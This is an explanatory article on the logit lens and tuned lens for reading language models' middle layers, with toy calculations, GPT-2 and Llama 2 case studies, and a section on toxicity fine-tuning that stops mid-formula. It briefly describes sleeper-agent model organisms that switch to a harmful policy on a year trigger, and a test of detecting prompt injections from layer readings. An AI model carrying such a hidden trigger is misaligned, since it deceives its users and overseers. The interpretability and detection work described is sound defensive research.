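# The logit lens and where fine-tuned behaviours sit inside language models

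## How the logit lens reads words out of a middle layer

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model is a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result passes through the output step that turns numbers into words. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's result, which yields a ranked list of words without any extra training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2 as the example.

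Researchers now use the logit lens on models fine-tuned to behave in unusual ways, such as keeping a word secret or hiding a bias, and they often report finding the behaviour in the middle layers. How much weight these findings deserve depends on what the lens computes and on what it means for a behaviour to be "in" a layer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Different models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The lens can only rank individual tokens, so a concept whose name spans several tokens will appear as a fragment, if at all.

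Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers modify it one after another. Nearly all current language models share a design, the transformer, in which a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never later ones). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

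h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ. The residual stream has one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. After layer 20, the vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. Because models differ in size, it helps to give a layer's position as a depth, a percentage of the model's layers. Layer 24 of 48 is at 50% depth.

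The model turns the last vector into a prediction in three steps. First, it normalises the vector. In the common variant RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which brings every vector to a standard size, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean beforehand and adds a learned offset at the end. Second, the model applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the normalised vector entry by entry with a token's row and adds up the products to get that token's logit, or raw score. Third, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

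A transformer does all this at every position in the text, although only the prediction at the last position determines the next word. Someone using the lens therefore chooses a position as well as a layer.

### The formula

The logit lens changes one thing in that output step. It takes the residual stream of layer ℓ where the model would take that of the last layer:

lens_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

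*TriLens* (2026), which uses the lens to detect hallucinations, gives the formula in this form. The "norm" is always the model's final normalisation, even though the intermediate layers have their own. Some accounts leave the norm out of the notation, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent description. The logit lens reading at layer ℓ is the word the model would predict if the update of every later layer were set to zero. In an actual run, those updates are not zero and are often large.

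The logit lens depends on where a model normalises. Most current models normalise a copy of the vector before each part of a layer and leave the residual stream unchanged. Some designs normalise the stream after adding each part's output, which rewrites it at every layer, so the plain formula does not work. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) handles this problem in a chess-playing network by zeroing the later updates but keeping the later normalisations.

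Multiplication by W_U is linear, so the logits of a sum are the sum of the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to split a prediction into direct contributions from each attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) and each MLP. Normalisation makes the split inexact, since its divisor depends on the whole vector. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the usual shortcut of holding the divisor fixed misjudged the direct effect of GPT-2 Small's attention heads by 49% on average. The error was zero in a version they had retrained to work without normalisation.

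### Why a middle layer is readable at all

Training scores a model only on its final output, so nothing in training requires the vector at layer 20 to make sense when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist describes a model for which the lens would fail completely. Each layer would first rotate the vector arbitrarily, then do its usual computation with weights adapted to the rotation. The model would keep all the information and make the same predictions as GPT-2, but the lens would produce gibberish at every intermediate layer.

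The post gives two reasons why real models tend not to end up like that. First, each layer adds to a shared vector, so leaving the coordinates unchanged (by adding zero) is easier than rotating them all. Coordinates therefore tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Second, models are trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights. One change of size 4 adds a penalty of 16, while four changes of size 1 add only 4 in total. This favours many small steps towards the answer over one large one, and small steps leave recognisable intermediate results.

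This argument relies on tendencies that hold only imperfectly. Belrose and colleagues found that in the model Pythia 12B, the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart. The last layer often differs sharply from those before it. Two later methods try to compensate for these differences. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, while the Jacobian lens adds one computed from the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer.

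### A toy model with three words

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of three numbers. The rows of its unembedding matrix are:

| Token | Row of W_U |
|---|---|
| gold | (2, 0, 0) |
| silver | (1, 1, 0) |
| the | (0, 2, 0) |

The example leaves out normalisation, which is a tolerable simplification for a first look. When Baroni and colleagues replaced every normalisation in GPT-2 XL with a fixed linear operation and trained the model a little further, its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose only from 2.37 to 2.40.

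Suppose that after a middle layer the residual stream is (1.5, 0.5, 4). The logit for "gold" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 3. For "silver" it is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and for "the" it is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Softmax turns 3, 2 and 1 into 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the lens's top word is "gold". A later layer then adds (−1, 1, 0). The stream becomes (0.5, 1.5, 4), the logits become 1, 2 and 3, and the model outputs "the" with a probability of 66.5%.

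Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to think of gold. The method appeals to people looking for hidden behaviour because it can reveal a word that is prominent in the middle layers but gone by the last one.

The lens can also give the wrong word in the same toy model. Suppose the middle layer stores its first two coordinates in swapped order, and a later layer swaps them back before the output. This is a milder version of nostalgebraist's rotation. A state that amounts to "gold" is then (0.5, 1.5, 4) in the middle layer, and the lens reads it as "the", with 66.5% probability. The later layer adds (1, −1, 0), which restores the order, and the model outputs "gold". Nothing in the lens's reading shows that it is wrong.

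Every row of the unembedding matrix has a zero in the third coordinate, so that coordinate has no direct effect on the logits. Changing it from 4 to 0 or 400 leaves the lens's reading at "gold", 66.5%. But if a later layer adds (−1, 1, 0) only when the third coordinate exceeds 2, the model outputs "the" when that coordinate is 4 and "gold" when it is 0. The lens therefore can't show whether the later layer will change the output from "gold" to "the".

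Real models have such coordinates, or something close to them. Researchers find them by ranking the directions of the residual stream according to how strongly the unembedding matrix converts them into logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small this strength drops sharply to almost nothing around the 755th of 768 directions. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) called the weakest 5% of directions the dark space and tested whether models use it. They gave models 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, each repeated once, so that a model could predict the second half by copying the first. They then swapped the dark components between sequences within windows of four layers, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged except for rescaling the vector to its original length. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell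 nearly to zero for windows starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. A control swap in other directions, matched to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, left copying largely intact.

A second test by the same group gave the models passages containing a false fact and checked whether they preferred the passage's answer to their own knowledge. Scrambling the dark components in layers 20–23 cut that preference in Qwen3-8B from 88% of cases to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. Recall of facts about cities, tested without a passage, fell only from 100% to 99%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a weaker version of the same pattern, falling from 83% to 65%. How much the lens misses evidently varies between models, but an empty reading is poor evidence that a layer holds nothing important.

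Adding normalisation back to the toy model changes the result slightly, because RMSNorm divides by the size of the whole vector, including the third coordinate. With all learned weights set to 1, the state (1.5, 0.5, 4) gives "gold" 47.3%, while (1.5, 0.5, 0) gives it 69.1%. The order of the words stays the same, but the large third coordinate flattens the probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* describes neurons in GPT-2 that write almost exclusively to directions like this, which are nearly invisible to the lens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds similar directions that shift how certain a model's output is, apparently through RMSNorm. So an ignored direction can change the lens's percentages, though it doesn't supply a word.

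### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a very common alternative that takes less computing power. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to selected weight matrices. For a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 2.56 million numbers, while a rank-32 correction has 102,400 and a rank-1 correction has 3,200. Whatever the input, a rank-1 correction can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the matrix's output.

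Both extremes occur in studies of emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples to misbehave much more widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct once with a single rank-1 correction and once with rank-32 corrections throughout. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also uses rank 32 and freezes the embedding layers, where tokens become vectors. Such choices affect how to interpret changes in the lens's readings. If fine-tuning leaves the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix alone, the lens converts the residual stream into words the same way before and after, so any difference in its readings must come from the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes them too, the difference may also come from the conversion.

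Researchers hope to find behavioural features in the residual stream. A behavioural feature is a direction in the model's activations (its internal vectors) that represents something the model has learned to do, prefer or conceal. The standard example is refusal of harmful requests. Barez and colleagues describe how to obtain a refusal direction by averaging the residual stream over prompts that the model refuses, then subtracting the average over matched prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of this vector to the stream while the model runs makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. This technique, called steering, shows that the direction influences refusal, but not that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

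To test whether a method finds hidden behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They make these by deliberately training in an unusual behaviour, and call them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. One well-known type, the sleeper agent, behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a harmful policy when the year is 2024. The survey reports that a probe, a simple linear detector applied to the residual stream, told the two conditions apart almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect). Unlike the logit lens, probes learn which directions to read from labelled examples, so they can pick up directions that the unembedding matrix ignores.

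Fine-tuning can open a gap between what a probe finds and what the lens reads. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) followed a piece of grammatical information, the identity of a sentence's "controller", through models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In the base models, a probe and the output step could both recover this information at the same layer. After instruction tuning, the output step could recover it only in later layers, although the probe still succeeded before then. Someone comparing logit-lens readings of the two models at one fixed layer could easily conclude that tuning had removed the information.

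### Three meanings of "stored in a layer"

The claim that a behaviour is located in, say, layer 20 may mean one of three things. The behaviour may be readable there, meaning that a lens or a probe can recover it from the residual stream. It may be causally used there, so that changing the stream at layer 20 changes what the model does. Or fine-tuning may have written it there by changing the weights of layer 20. The logit lens tests only whether the behaviour is readable.

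Even in the toy model, one of these can hold without the others. Suppose fine-tuning altered only an early layer, which now puts the 4 into the third coordinate where the original model had a 0. The word "gold" is readable at the middle layer both before and after fine-tuning. The concealment is not readable there, but it is causally present, because resetting the 4 to 0 at that point makes the model output "gold". Fine-tuning changed no weights in the middle layer. The claim that "the secret is in the middle layer" is therefore true if it refers to the word, partly true if it refers to the concealment, and false if it refers to the training.

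Reading a word from a vector shows that the two are correlated, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that link. Causal evidence requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies a vector from one run of the model into another and observes the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one about the city of the Eiffel Tower and one about the city of the Colosseum. They copy the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower" from the first run into the same layer of the second. This changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the lens ranks "France" first for that vector and "Paris" only third.

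The mismatch can be much wider than that, in both directions. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that late layers of language models hold organised information about the size of numbers, but intervening there doesn't change how the models compare numbers. Intervening in early layers does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. The vectors for the objects influence the answer in the middle layers, where a probe can barely decode the count, but not in the final layers, where a probe decodes it accurately. Neither study covers fine-tuned behaviours, but both show that the layer where information is easiest to read may not be the layer where it affects the output.

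Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The logit lens recovered the correct answers better after fine-tuning, mostly in later layers, and activations changed most in about the last 10% of layers. The researchers then estimated which internal connections the models depended on for each task, and confirmed by patching that disrupting these did far more harm than disrupting randomly chosen ones. The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers that had changed most, so a large change at a layer doesn't prove that the layer matters for the task. The models were small (7 billion parameters at most) and the tasks were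 ordinary, so a concealed behaviour might be distributed differently.

A changed activation does not show where the changed weights are. The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever an early layer adds remains in later layers unless something cancels it. For example, a model with one rank-1 correction, like the one in *An Emergent Mirage*, has weights that differ from the original's in a single known place, but its activations may differ everywhere downstream. Finding where training introduced a behaviour requires testing the weights themselves, for instance by restoring the original weights of one layer at a time and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

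Interventions also have limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component contributes). Steering can establish relevance without showing the role. A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because later parts of the model can partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads.

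A successful intervention at one layer also doesn't show whether other layers would have worked as well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that carried each of 652 facts known to the model GPT-J. They then overwrote the facts with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of a single MLP. The patching results barely helped predict where editing would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the relation between the patching results and editing success was slightly negative. ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. An experimenter who picked one middle layer in advance, edited it and saw the fact change therefore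 could not conclude that the fact was stored in the middle.

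## GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 2: where the reading works and where it fails

Researchers can use the logit lens to look for a hidden behaviour in a middle layer only if it produces sensible words there. It did so for GPT-2, the first model nostalgebraist tried it on, but not for several models that other groups released soon afterwards. The tuned lens fixes most of those failures, but it can also erase the readings a researcher wants to see. For Llama 2, the logit lens produces sensible words in the middle layers, but researchers still disagree about what those words mean.

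### GPT-2 in 2020

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and charted the lens's top word at every second layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right grammatical type or style, and still later ones gave better guesses, although some positions skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before the model output the correct "oregressive". The guesses converge on the model's final output even when that output is wrong. After "model with 175", earlier layers gave "million" and the model finally output a comma, but the real next word was "billion".

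The top word is a crude summary of the ranking, so the post also tracked the rank of the word the model would finally predict. By the middle layers, that word was usually near the top. Belrose and colleagues later found support for this gradual refinement in another model, Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error at least 95% of the time, if only slightly. Deleting any single layer other than the first, which was crucial, barely changed the model's predictions.

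The first layer also stood out in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so before any layer has run, the lens more or less returns the input token. After a single layer, the input token was no longer visible through the lens, though nostalgebraist had expected it to fade gradually as the output token took over.

The post measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the tuned lens also relies on. For two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens, it is

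D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. In the three-word toy model, the middle layer read as 66.5% "gold", 24.5% "silver" and 9.0% "the", while the final output had the figures for "gold" and "the" the other way round. With the output as p and the reading as q, the divergence is 0.665 × log₂(0.665/0.090) + 0 + 0.090 × log₂(0.090/0.665), or about 1.66 bits. By this kind of measure, GPT-2's distribution after one layer already looked more like its final output than like its input.

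nostalgebraist explained this as the effect of a deadline. Each position has 48 layers in which to turn the current token into a prediction of the next one, so any layers spent preserving the input are lost to the prediction.

### The word that surfaced late

One example didn't fit this explanation well. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 the text "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by a second sentence that repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranked "plasma" low at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of "plasma" that it could copy, and the lens did not display that record as the word.

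The post considers the possibility that the vector encodes "the kind of word that comes after plasma" instead of the word itself. nostalgebraist was not convinced, partly because every layer would have to learn that mapping separately. If the idea were right, the early readings should also have looked like naive guesses at the next word, but they were just as often oddities such as "Garland".

Two readers then pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, so it was misleading to picture a path that leaps away from the input. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input's side, the jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000. At the position of the first "plasma", the word was preserved unusually well. nostalgebraist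 guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not preserved in the same way at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

As this example shows, someone looking for a concealed word can miss it by reading only the last position or only the top ten tokens. The word may be available to the model at an earlier position but show no sign at the last one, or it may sit at rank 500. According to the post, the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

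### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The plain lens produced almost nothing useful on GPT-Neo. To fix this, nostalgebraist let the model's last layer run as usual and skipped only the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly helped. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21, about 66% of the way through the model.

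The lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and on Meta's small OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top word was often the input token, which had disappeared from the lens's readings in GPT-2. This could easily mislead someone studying a fine-tuned model. If the prompt mentions a password and the lens shows "password" in the middle layers, that may only reflect how that model family stores its input.

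Even where the readings look reasonable, the lens can give too much probability to some words whatever the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large body of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

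A bias of this size undermines the idea that the lens shows a belief changing as evidence comes in. If a layer gives a word too little probability on every text, one can predict before seeing any text that later layers will raise it. Interpreting a suspicious word in a middle layer therefore requires a comparison, either with the same layer on unrelated text or with the model before fine-tuning.

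### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens follows from asking what the logit lens leaves out. Write F_k for the update that layer k adds. The model's real output, starting from the residual stream after layer ℓ, is

output = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L))

where L is the last layer. The logit lens drops the F terms. If these are far from zero on average, the final normalisation and unembedding matrix receive a vector unlike any they met in training. The first correction is therefore to replace the missing sum with a constant vector b_ℓ, learned separately for each layer.

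A constant can't fix everything, because layers also differ in how they arrange information. Some entries of the residual stream vary enormously, and these outliers are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two that dominate the statistics of everything after it. So the second correction multiplies the vector by a learned matrix A_ℓ, which can rotate, stretch and mix its entries:

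tuned_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant. Training starts with A_ℓ set to leave the vector unchanged and b_ℓ set to zero, which makes the formula identical to the logit lens. The model stays frozen while training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make D(output ‖ tuned_ℓ) as small as possible on average, so the target is the model's own final distribution. If Belrose and colleagues had used the true next word as the target, the lens might have learned things about language that the model hadn't.

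Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. A full set of lenses trains in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. In the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million parameters per layer, some thirty times as many as A_ℓ. The group found that learning these matrices was slower and often gave worse predictions.

In the version of the toy model where the middle layer stores its first two coordinates in swapped order, the logit lens gave "the" instead of "gold". The tuned lens gives the right word if its matrix A swaps them back. It can also use a coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores. In the version where a later layer changes "gold" to "the" only if the third coordinate is large, A can subtract a quarter of that coordinate from the first and add the same amount to the second. The tuned lens then gives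 "the" when the third coordinate is 4 and "gold" when it is 0, which matches the model's final output.

But in the original example, training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the final "the", so it learns b = (−1, 1, 0), or something equivalent, and no longer shows "gold" in the middle layer. The developers of the Jacobian lens later also complained that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps.

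### What the correction gains

The tuned lens clearly outperforms the logit lens on the measures it was built for. Belrose and colleagues report that it has lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a set of probabilities predicts the actual text) across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, then erased each one from the running model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model, and the sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. This evidence is causal, but it concerns predictions on ordinary text rather than any particular behaviour.

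The results on practical tasks are more mixed. One test measured how well prompt injections could be detected from changes in Pythia 12B's predictions across its layers. Prompt injections are instructions inserted into a prompt to override the user's. On yes/no questions, the tuned lens combined with a standard outlier detector reached an AUROC of 100%, against 61% for the logit lens with the same detector. But a simple baseline that used middle-layer activations and no lens also scored 100%. On questions about the duration and timing of events, the baseline scored 100% and the tuned lens at most 74%.

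"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, when used with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On conversations it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text its divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. A researcher can therefore train the lens on the original model, which hasn't learned to conceal anything, so the lens can't learn the concealment either. Vicuna is an ordinary chat model, however, so the result may not hold for a model trained to keep a secret.

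In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters whose internal units take values between 0 and 1, to make them easier to interpret. Raw decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.05 to 0.08. A learned linear lens raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36, so roughly two readings in three were still wrong.

Oskin illustrates the gain with the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". The raw lens showed the relevant words only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" was among the top five words for a layer-3 update, and "opposite" was the top word for a layer-5 update. Part of this six-layer difference may arise because Oskin read the raw lens only at the final position, but read the tuned lens at whichever position was most relevant to the task for each update.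 The model also comes from a single training run and has an unusual design, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

### English words, or concepts near English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, passes through English when it works in other languages. English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers chose the logit lens over a tuned lens, which learns to map intermediate states to the model's final output. If an intermediate state did correspond to English, a tuned lens would show the final, non-English word instead.

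A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent, here "flower", at every layer. In all three sizes of Llama 2, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, even though the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it, and then rose steeply in the last five layers.

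In the largest model, with 80 layers, English dominated the lens's output from layer 41 to layer 70, or 51% to 88% depth. Wendler and colleagues argued on geometric grounds against concluding that Llama 2 translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They measured how closely each vector aligned with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely a typical token's row does, and called this token energy. It stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese took over. So while the lens assigned a high probability to English, most of the vector pointed in directions that hardly affect the lens's output.

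"Do Llamas Work in English?" interprets the middle layers as representing concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to others because the model saw so much English in training. On this account, the state for "fleur" contains the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the language of the answer, and "flower" is the nearest word. The logit lens can't show a concept without a language, because it only ranks tokens and the vocabulary has no token for a flower in no particular language. Such a concept would still appear as a word in some language.

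The lens alone can't decide between these accounts, since both predict "flower". In a follow-up, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned to activation patching. They ran Llama 2 7B on one prompt that asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and on another that asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They then copied the last position's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, through all 32 layers:

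| Layer of the copied vector | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The instruction to answer in Italian is thus in place by layer 12, before the concept arrives. Dumas and colleagues suggest that a function vector may carry this instruction. Function vectors make a model perform a task, and a lens sometimes cannot read them at all. A vector copied from the later layers carries both the concept of a book and the instruction to express it in Italian. If it carried only the English word "book", nothing would have made the second run switch to Italian.

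Dumas and colleagues also averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts in several languages and had the model translate the average. Its translations improved, which would be surprising if each language had its own version of the concept. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that the model converts every input into English, because in that case the average would be a cleaner version of the same English word and should also improve the translations.

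### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that they do. The researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covers 23 languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for articles and prepositions. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but not the small words between them.

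Schut and colleagues added causal evidence from steering. They pushed text in other languages towards topics such as animals, and vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the text's own language. They conclude that the models choose content words in a space centred on English. The concept account can also explain this result, because a model trained mostly on English may represent its concepts most cleanly when the examples are English. The result does rule out a perfectly neutral concept space, but Wendler and colleagues had not claimed one.

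The language of the readings also depends on the training data. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script in BLOOM. BLOOM tends to echo its input, but echoing can't explain the mixture, which appeared even when the input was Chinese.

A more basic objection is that the logit lens itself produces some of the English it shows. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same vectors: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric probe that learns which region of activation space each language occupies. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question. In Llama-3.1, between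 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, the logit lens still showed strong English where the geometric probe already pointed to the question's language.

None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens favours the final output by design, and the geometric probe learns from texts in each language, so it tends to pick up traces of the input. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that without a known right answer they can't say which method, if any, reflects the model's actual computation. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning and found little systematic shift towards English, much less than the changes during the original training.

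Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, questioned the other half of the concept account, the idea that middle-layer representations are independent of language. They took 400,000 sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions and averaged Llama 3.2 1B's vectors over each whole sentence. At layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of sentences in each language lay closest to the centre of their own language, so the input language is still clearly represented halfway through the model. This doesn't contradict the English readings, because an average over all the words of a sentence can preserve their language while the vector at the last position, which produces the next word, lies near an English token.

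Qian and Scherrer (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one language pair and badly in another, then copied the last position's vector from the successful run into the failing one. They swept all 34 layers for one pair, then tried 18 of them. As a control, they copied a vector from a successful translation of a different sentence.

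When the successful run had English as its target, copying its vector at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. Translation quality rose by 28.5 points (on a scale based on overlapping characters and words) whether the vector came from the right sentence or the wrong one, so the vector carried an instruction to write English but not the content of the sentence. Content transferred one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the vector from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a specific language other than English settled only at layer 24, 71% of the way through the model. Two other models showed the same order, and the timing mostly agreed with the logit lens.

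This order suggests how a concept could read as an English word. If the stream already contains a general push towards English when the content arrives, the effects of the push and the content on the logits roughly add up. The content can raise the logits of the words for "flower" in several languages at once, and the push then makes the English word rank highest. This explanation fits the view of Wendler and colleagues better than it fits the idea that the model literally translates into English, but nobody has yet tested it on Llama 2.

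Qian and Scherrer then looked for the same signals with sparse autoencoders, trained networks that split an activation into a few active features. Copying the early push towards English changed the output, but no set of features reproduced that effect. The features clearly showed the later distinction between related target languages, but changing it at the last position did not change the output language.

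## Toxic words and deleted facts that stay readable after training hides them

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it from producing something, such as insults or a private person's address. If the training works, the output changes, but the material may still be in the model, and a further small change could then bring it back. The logit lens is an obvious way to check, since it reads the layers before the output. Researchers have tried it on toxic language and on deleted facts and found a good deal left in both cases, but it is less clear how much what remains explains.

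### Preference training on GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 Medium before and after training it to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

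Here y₊ is the preferred continuation and y₋ is the rejected one. π is a continuation's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the preferences count. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the bracket equals log 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. The formula uses only the probabilities of continuations, so DPO does not directly reward removing anything from the inner layers.

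The group built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia prompts. After training, they gave the model 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. The average score from an automated toxicity detector, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

### Swear words in the weights

The search for toxicity inside the model relied on a way of taking an MLP apart. Each MLP in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v:

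MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = GeLU(x · k_i)

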